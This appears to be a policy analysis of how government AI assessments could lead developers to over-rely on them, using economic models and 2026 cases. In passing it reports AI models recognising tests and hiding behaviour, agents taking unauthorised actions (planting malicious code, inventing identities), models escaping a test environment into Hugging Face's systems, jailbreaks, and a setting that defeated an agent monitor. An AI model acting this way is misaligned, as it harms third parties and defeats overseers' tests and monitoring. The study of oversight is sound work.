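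With some kinds of assessment, the findings and the company's response will almost certainly stay private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers evaluators who work inside a company and give it their full findings before publishing anything. In one version, the public learns only which company they reviewed, for what purpose and when. Such a review could completely change a company's plans without adding a finding or a response to the Belfer Center's count.

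The sample also combines government institutes with academics and independent evaluators, so the 86 per cent figure doesn't measure how developers treat governments. A company might take UK AISI much more seriously than a university paper. If governments had produced no more than 25 of the significant-risk findings, companies could have responded publicly to all of those and still left 154 other findings unanswered.

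Even if developers did ignore most unfavourable findings, they could still rely too much on favourable ones. The study tracks responses only to unfavourable findings, and a favourable finding doesn't call for a mitigation that researchers could count. A company that wanted to release a model could quietly treat a favourable government result as permission and find reasons to doubt an unfavourable one.

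Suppose, as before, that five developers' tests and one shared government assessment each wrongly clear a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If each developer releases its model when either its own test or the government's assessment clears it, each will release a dangerous model 19 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer releases a dangerous model is 47 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if they all ignored the government's assessment. The chance that all five do is 10 per cent, the same as if they relied only on the government's assessment.

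Selective use of an assessment therefore has the disadvantages of both independent judgement and deference. But it would suit a company that wanted to sell its models, because the company would hold back only 1 per cent of the safe ones.

The Belfer Center's results are consistent with this kind of selective use, but also with companies paying little attention to outsiders at all. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to find cases in which a company's own tests indicated danger, the government's were reassuring, and the company went ahead. Companies have little reason to publicise such decisions.

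### What held models back in 2026?

The American government forced two models off the market in 2026, but an assessment by its testing centre doesn't seem to have been the reason. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

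According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that a cybersecurity chief executive who saw the research said it wasn't geared towards offensive purposes. Anthropic said at the time that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

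Anthropic then tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, some of them much less capable, and all eight could produce it. The company concluded that the Amazon method hadn't exposed any dangerous ability unique to Fable 5. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day, though Mythos 5 was available only to approved organisations.

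A government assessment apparently played a part in the later stages. Researchers from the American centre tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, their judgement of the old safeguards was hard to reconcile with the order. The public also learned of this favourable result from Anthropic itself, at a time when the centre wasn't publishing its own assessments.

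Anthropic's new classifier would meet the Belfer Center's definition of a response, since it was a specific safeguard that the company publicly attributed to a finding. But Anthropic added the classifier while maintaining that the finding was minor, and it had strong reasons to satisfy the government whatever it thought of the evidence. A company's actions after an adverse finding therefore don't necessarily show how far it has changed its mind.

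OpenAI's most prominent decisions to restrict or delay a model in 2026 seem to have depended more on internal evidence than on government assessments. In *Path to Astra*, it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability under its own safety policy. Less than a month later, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

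OpenAI reportedly delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. It probably wouldn't have acted on them if it had been waiting for a government to tell it what was dangerous. However, the government's role in the Critical designation is uncertain, because OpenAI had also submitted Astra for official review and the results are secret.

In October, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI described the offensive cyber capability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as "by design, below what our pipeline can produce", in a passage quoted by Zvi. Moonshot planned to keep its downloadable models behind the best closed ones in this area. It explained its caution by comparing itself with its rivals rather than by citing a government finding, although the American and British institutes had published an assessment of its previous model in July.

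Anthropic also went without a government test that it had previously allowed. In September it released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations after declining to let UK AISI test the model first, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. In Anthropic's own assessment, the new model took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulation runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5, though the company cautioned that this test doesn't predict real behaviour. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep the model within the United States, but a company that depended on UK AISI's judgement would probably have found it harder to go without the test.

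These cases are an unreliable sample because they became news when a government or a company restricted a model or kept an evaluator out. In the most worrying kind of overreliance, a favourable government result would persuade a company to ignore its own doubts and release a model as usual. Nobody outside the company would notice unless something went wrong.

### Do governments present their tests as safety certificates?

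The UK's AI Security Institute has been fairly clear about the limits of its work. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of AI safety, which is different from approving products. When the institute later published its first report on trends in frontier AI, the UK government stressed that every system tested had safeguards that could still be bypassed in some way.

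That was true even though safeguards had improved. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Several hours of work might still not have deterred an attacker much.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially as some dangers now emerge during development, before a release test would normally take place. A favourable result just before release would give little information about what the model could do inside the company in the preceding months.

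The British magazine Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to UK AISI but complained that its methods and those of its American counterpart weren't standardised. Some critics argue that, without common standards, the tests can't be a basis for declaring a model safe or unsafe. A separate Raconteur article advised companies that buy AI services to do their own checks on products the institute had tested.

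Evaluators outside government are no more confident. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that tests of many AI agents working together have more sources of variance than tests of a single model, which makes them less precise in this report's terms. The same problem affects developers' internal tests, so it isn't necessarily a reason to give the government's tests less weight than before.

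Warnings like these should discourage overreliance, but they may not prevent it. The voters in Edinburgh knew how often their expert was wrong and still followed the expert too much. AI companies employ specialists who understand the limits of testing, but the companies' executives, customers and investors may remember only that a government tested the model.

### Could one flaw mislead several developers at once?

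Developers can share an error without any of them trusting a government too much, because several of them use the same outside evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the outside evaluators in the system cards were few and recurred across developers, and that some received money from the developers they helped evaluate. Irregular, for example, evaluated GPT-5.5 for OpenAI and supplied one of the cyber benchmarks that Anthropic used for Opus 5.

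In 2026, cyber tests that Irregular ran for several developers reached real computer systems outside the test environment. The incidents show that a weakness in how one contractor sets up or contains its tests can affect more than one company. Irregular is a private company, but a shared government assessor could create the same problem. The incidents aren't evidence that developers misjudged a model's risk because they relied on Irregular. If anything, the tests revealed dangerous behaviour that a better-contained exercise might not have.

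UK AISI had a related problem in its own cyber testing, where it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected it. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Investigators found no real-world harm.

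After this and other incidents, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. These steps were sensible, but the pause meant less outside evidence for a time. If several developers use the same evaluator and all suspend their tests after an accident, they will all lose that evidence at the same time.

Models that recognise tests could cause a more serious common error, because they could mislead every evaluator at once. Besides OpenAI's finding about Astra, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave evidence that models can recognise tests. The model mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor, which looked like an improvement, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

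Even a small chance that a model recognises both tests and hides its behaviour is enough to undo much of the benefit of a second test. Suppose the government's and the developer's tests each wrongly clear a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly clear it 1 per cent of the time. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the model recognises both tests and hides its behaviour, that figure rises to about 6 per cent. Adding a third test of the same quality, which the model would recognise under the same conditions, lowers the chance that every test wrongly clears it only to 5.1 per cent.

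More tests of the same kind are therefore not much help, whoever runs them. Evidence that doesn't depend on how a model behaves when it is watched would be more useful. For Opus 5, Anthropic analysed the model's internal workings and monitored how its staff used the model. The monitoring found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked. A government tester with access only to the finished model couldn't have collected that evidence.

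## How could an assessment be issued so that developers keep using their own evidence?

A government worried about overreliance can limit who sees its assessment, ask developers for their own judgement first, change what the assessment contains, or change what a favourable result allows a developer to do. Economists have mostly studied the first option, which is also the hardest to defend when the model is dangerous.

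### Should only some developers see it?

Cornand and Heinemann (2006), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, kept Morris and Shin's model but let the authority show its signal to only a share P of the group. Developers who see it know that some rivals haven't, so it is a poorer guide to what those rivals will do. They therefore give it a weight of

a/(a + b(1 − rP)),

which is lower than the weight they would give it if everyone had seen it. The rest use only their own tests. Society's loss, averaged over both groups, is

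P[a + b(1 − rP)²]/[a + b(1 − rP)]² + (1 − P)/b.

The share that makes this smallest is (a + b)/(3rb), or everyone if that comes to more than 1.

Suppose a company's test is typically off by 10 points and the government's by 20 (a = 0.25 and b = 1), and r is 0.75. As before, the loss is 1.25 if all developers see the government's score and 1.00 if there is no assessment. The average loss is lowest, at 0.92, when 56 per cent of developers see the score. Those developers give it a weight of 0.3, rather than the 0.5 they would give it if all developers saw it, and their loss is 0.85. The loss for the other developers stays at 1.00.

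| Precision of the government's test (a) | Best share to inform | Loss at that share | Loss if everyone sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 50% | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 89% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Cornand and Heinemann conclude that an authority should always make its signal as precise as it can and, if the signal is still imprecise, share it with only some of the audience. When r is 0.75, withholding the result from some developers is best until the government's test is 1.25 times as precise as a developer's own. But the benefit is very small near that threshold. When the two tests are equally precise, withholding the result from one developer in nine lowers the loss by only about 0.01.

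Withholding a hazard finding from some developers looks unwise, even for the larger gains. With five developers, informing 56 per cent means telling about three. The other two would keep releasing models unaware of a danger the government had found, and for theft or cyber misuse, one bad release may be enough to cause serious harm. They could not count on their rivals to tell them. Cornand and Heinemann found that no informed member of the group would want to pass the signal on to everybody, because sharing it gives up an advantage. That reluctance helps a central bank keep its audience small, but it would leave the AI companies most in need of a warning dependent on competitors who gain from their ignorance.

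Politics also limits how selectively a government can share its assessment. *Can central banks talk too much* (Cornand and Heinemann) concedes that central banks in democratic societies have to be accountable, and so can't withhold the most important information from parts of the public. *Welfare fragmented information effects* (Trabelsi, 2024) reports a concern about fairness to the people left uninformed. A government that briefed only three of five AI companies would give those three a commercial advantage.

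The case for withholding also weakens if agreement has some value to society. *Business cycle fluctuations and monetary policy under heterogeneous information* (Baeriswyl, Clerc and Cornand, 2025) gives a more general formula for the best share. An earlier example put r* at about 0.44 for five developers when the least cautious one determines the danger. At that value, the best share in the example above rises from 56 to 91 per cent.

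Developers also may not overreact enough to justify withholding the assessment from some of them. Many of the Strasbourg players reasoned only as far as working out what rivals would do if those rivals cared only about accuracy. If developers did the same, the loss would be 0.87 with everyone informed and 0.90 with only 56 per cent informed.

### Could each developer get a different version?

Instead of choosing recipients, the government could add a separate random error to each developer's copy of the assessment. Baeriswyl and colleagues show that this can do exactly as much good as limiting the audience. In the example, the added error would typically be 20 points, as large as the error the government's test already has, and the loss would again be 0.92. In a laboratory comparison they cite, both methods reduced overreaction, though by less than the theory predicts. However, officials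 seem very unlikely to send five developers five figures that they know to be wrong.

*Optimal communication* (Morris and Shin, 2007) describes a trade-off between how precise a message is and how far the group shares an understanding of it. In the paper's model, as Trabelsi describes it, the authority gives each of n parts of the group its own signal. If the group has no other public evidence and the signals' errors are independent, each developer gives its signal a weight of a/(a + b(1 − r/n)).

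Suppose r is 0.75 and the government can run tests with a total precision of 0.25. If it runs one test and shows every developer the result, the loss is 1.25. If it runs two tests, each half as precise, and shows each result to a different half of the developers, the loss is 0.92. With a total precision of 1, the single test is slightly better, with a loss of 0.68 compared with 0.70.

No developer gets a falsified number under this scheme, but the two tests would need different methods, because two write-ups of one test would repeat the same error. Each half of the industry would also lack a finding that the government has, so most of the objections to withholding apply here too.

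### What if developers shared their evidence as well?

The government's score has extra influence because it is the only result that all the developers know. If they also shared their own results with one another, that extra influence would disappear. With a and b both equal to 1, five private tests and one government test have a total precision of 6 if their errors are independent. The typical error falls to 4.1 points, compared with 7.1 for a developer that makes the best use of its own test and the government's. In the first section's example, every developer would arrive at 58 and hold its model back.

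The matching motive does no harm in this case, because the best estimate of the risk is also the best guess at what rivals will choose. The five developers share all the remaining error, but it is much smaller. Even a planner who cared only about the industry's average choice would be better off, since the error in that average would fall from 5.5 points to 4.1.

Pooling helps less if the tests share flaws. If the errors of any two tests had a correlation of 0.25, the pooled estimate would typically be off by 6.1 points. Pooling three independent tests would give a smaller error.

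Pooling also weakens the incentive to test. Suppose r is zero, each unit of precision costs the same, and a developer on its own would buy a precision of 1. If all results go into a pool, the five developers together will buy a precision of only 1, because each stops paying once the pool is precise enough for its own purposes. Each would be no better informed than it was alone, though together they would spend four-fifths less. This is a poor result for risks that fall mostly on other people, so a pool would probably need a minimum contribution from each member.

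Test records can also expose secrets. A record can reveal what a rival's model can do and how the rival's engineers got it to do so, and a record of a successful cyberattack may contain the attack itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses similar risks from letting outsiders into a developer's offices and describes precautions from other industries. Companies planning a merger put competitively sensitive documents in isolated "clean rooms", where the operator logs access and nobody can take material away. In American patent cases, experts read source code on the owner's secured computers.

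A neutral body could do something similar for safety tests by examining each company's evidence on the company's premises and giving the other companies only the score and its likely error. Those two numbers are enough to apply the theoretical model. Somebody would still have to check the method behind them, since a company could exaggerate the precision of a test that made its AI look safe.

A developer would also have to remember that the pooled figure already includes its own test. If it counted that test again by averaging the two equally, its typical error would rise from 4.1 points to 6.1.

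### What if developers had to commit themselves first?

An easier arrangement is for each developer to file a dated risk judgement, with its evidence, before seeing the government's assessment. The 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 would leave some time for this. If the government sealed its own assessment on the same day, neither side could copy the other's answer.

Filing wouldn't remove developers' motive to match the government's score, but it would let officials measure how far each developer moved towards that score, which outsiders can't do today. Officials could also compare the developer's result with the government's before either was revised, which would make a faulty test easier to spot.

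The filings would also preserve the test results that an information cascade hides. But unless someone reads the filings together and acts on what they find, the developers will all still follow the assessment.

A safety team that has put a score on record may not want to change it, even when the government's evidence deserves half the weight. Giving the government's assessment too little weight is usually less dangerous than giving it too much, because developers are then less likely to all fail at once.

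A developer could also file whatever it expects the government to find, without doing much testing. Officials could discourage this by asking for predictions about particular tests, such as whether the model will get through a given simulated network without help. They can check such a prediction within weeks, whereas they may never learn whether an overall risk score of 62 was right.

Lawyers would object to filing a high risk score for a model the developer then releases, because anyone who later sued the developer could use the score against it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions a case in which a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer might file something vague to limit this legal risk. However, the same risk gives a careful company a reason to explain in writing why the government's evidence changed its mind.

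### Should the government report evidence or a verdict?

Suppose a developer's own test gives a score of 55, where 50 or more is dangerous, and the government announces only that the model has passed. If the government's score was 49, the model still has about a 61 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it was 30, the chance is about 14 per cent. Both figures assume that the two tests are equally precise, with independent errors, and that the developer has no other evidence. A developer told only that the model passed can't tell these cases apart, so its own result is of little use.

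An assessment should give an estimate of its total error along with its score. That estimate should include doubts about the method, not only the sampling error from running a limited number of trials. Suppose developers think the government's test is typically off by 10 points, like their own. They will then give it half the weight, even if none of them has a motive to match the others. If it is really off by 20 points, their typical error will be 11.2 points, compared with 10 if they had ignored the government's test and 8.9 if they had known its true error.

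A full report has a second advantage, which follows from Morris and Shin's trade-off. It is more informative than a simple verdict but a weaker guide to what rivals will do. Every developer understands a pass in the same way and knows that the others do too, but each will read 80 pages of test results somewhat differently because it notices what bears on its own models. The report has this effect without being made deliberately vague.

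Secrecy makes it harder for developers to keep using their own evidence on cyber risk. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* accepts that classifying the American benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, but warns that developers' staff without security clearance may not learn the results. In that case, the people who ran a company's own tests might hear only whether the model was "covered", which they could not weigh against their own findings. Giving a few members of each safety team clearance would help, as would an unclassified summary with separate scores and errors for the model's abilities and for the harm they could do.

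A government can also misjudge how precise its own assessment is, and outsiders might notice. In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the classified benchmark. These centres already have secure facilities and experience of AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under contract for the department.

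This looks worthwhile, because an error in the benchmark affects every participating developer. In the first section's example, the test method accounted for 64 of the 100 units of error variance. If an outside check removed half of that, the typical error of every government finding would fall from 10 points to 8.2. The centres don't need the developers' money, but their independence is limited because they depend on government sponsors and have long worked with the agencies whose benchmark they would be criticising.

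### Could a favourable finding count for less than an adverse one?

Under a one-sided rule, an adverse government finding can stop a release, but a favourable one can't replace the developer's own case that the model is safe. This prevents a developer from treating a favourable finding as permission while arguing away an adverse one. It is the both-must-clear rule described earlier. In the example with independent errors, that rule cut the chance of at least one wrong clearance from 41 per cent to 4.1 per cent, but made each developer hold back 19 per cent of its safe models.

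The rule works however strong the matching motive is, as long as developers run real tests of their own. A company could comply by using a test that never fails anything. If every company did so, the chance of a wrong clearance would be 10 per cent, the same as with the government's assessment alone. That is still far lower than 41 per cent, but the whole industry would again depend on one judgement.

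False alarms are the main drawback, because one mistaken government warning stops every developer. An appeal would reduce them. A second, independent government team would retest any model that fails, and the model would stay blocked only if it failed again. Each developer would then hold back about 11 per cent of its safe models instead of 19. But a dangerous model would also have two chances to pass the government's test, so the chance that at least one developer wrongly clears its model would rise from 4.1 per cent to 7.8.

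The executive order doesn't give American officials the power to block a release, so for now developers would have to adopt this rule themselves. A company could state in its safety policy that a favourable government result won't reduce the evidence it requires from its own staff.

### Who should answer for a mistake?

Liability for harm could directly reduce the motive to match relative to the motive to be accurate. With r at 0.75, a developer's payoff gives accuracy a weight of 0.25 and matching 0.75. If the prospect of paying victims raised the weight on accuracy to 0.75, the two weights would be equal, and r would in effect be 0.5. At that level, a public signal in Morris and Shin's model is never worse than none, however imprecise it is.

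Liability also gives developers a reason to keep testing. In the earlier example, the developer that cancelled a $2 million testing programme would run it if it were liable for more than half of the others' losses.

Liability can encourage developers to keep using their own evidence only if they remain liable after a favourable assessment. If passing a government test protected a company from lawsuits, its incentive to look further would be weakest when the government had wrongly cleared a dangerous model. If courts asked only whether a developer had done what its rivals did, liability would strengthen developers' motive to match each other instead of weakening it. Courts also can't make a company pay the full cost of a catastrophe when that cost exceeds what the company is worth.

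A legal duty on developers to assess their own models applies whether or not anyone sues afterwards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes several such provisions. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This covers models in use inside the company, whose risks a test just before public release might catch too late. But it's hard to judge the quality of an assessment from a summary.

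Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. They must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. The auditor can find that a company skipped tests it had promised to run, which would expose the crudest form of crowding out. But a company could run every test, defer to the government anyway, and still pass the audit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. This adds evidence, but several companies might end up using the same few evaluators.

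None of these provisions, as quoted, requires a developer to explain how it weighed its own evidence against a government's. The developer could explain this in an extra paragraph of a report it already has to write.

### What could assessors inside the company add?

Embedded assessors work in a developer's offices with roughly an employee's access. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the tester found that changing one setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, which made it much less likely to monitor them. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

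In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Their assessment was seriously limited because they couldn't question the model involved and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

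Embedded assessors would be most useful for misalignment, where a government test of the finished model may be much less precise than a developer's own evidence. In the earlier example, if access to staff and records reduced the assessors' typical error from 30 points to 12, sharing their finding would lower the developers' error from 10 points to 9.2 instead of raising it. This assumes that the assessors' errors are independent of the developers', which is less likely when both work from the same records.

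The paper recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could remove sensitive information but not merely embarrassing findings, and the assessors would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. The paper also mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings were published. These would be a mistake if other companies used the reports to judge risk, because developers with bad results would withdraw more often and the published reports would look too reassuring.

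Assessors could also check whether a developer's filed judgement matched what its staff believed, and whether the tests behind it took place. But few organisations are qualified to do this. If the same small team moved from one company to the next, it would miss the same problems at each one.

### Which remedies are worth having if overreliance is rare?

Nobody knows how large r is for AI developers, so a remedy is safer if it also helps when r is zero. The table uses the earlier example, in which the government's test has a precision of 0.25 and each company's test has a precision of 1.

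| Way of issuing the assessment | Loss if r = 0.75 | Loss if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees it | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Five developers add their own results | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Outside checks double its precision | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Liability triples the weight on accuracy | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Only 56% of developers see it | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Each copy has its own added error | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The first measures to adopt are probably reporting the government's evidence and likely error, and asking developers to file their own judgements before they see its assessment. The table leaves both out because the model takes them for granted. Reporting the evidence and likely error helps developers whether or not they want to match one another. Filing judgements first takes little effort, and it is useful even when r is zero because cascades can still hide developers' evidence. It would also show whether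 overreliance was common enough to justify more demanding measures.

Outside checks on the government's method rank next, followed by embedded assessors, who cost more but can see evidence that nobody else outside the company can. Liability and legal duties to self-assess don't reduce the loss in the table if r is zero, but they still give developers a reason to keep testing when a government offers to do it for them. Pooling has by far the largest effect on accuracy and ranks lower only because it requires competitors to reveal so much. A pool limited to hazards they all face, such as how quickly attackers exploit new software flaws, might be a practical start.

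The value of the one-sided rule depends more on the kind of harm than on r, and the rule suits weapons better than ordinary product faults. Withholding the assessment from some developers or making it less precise should rank last among the options, because either would leave the industry less informed if overreliance turned out to be rare.
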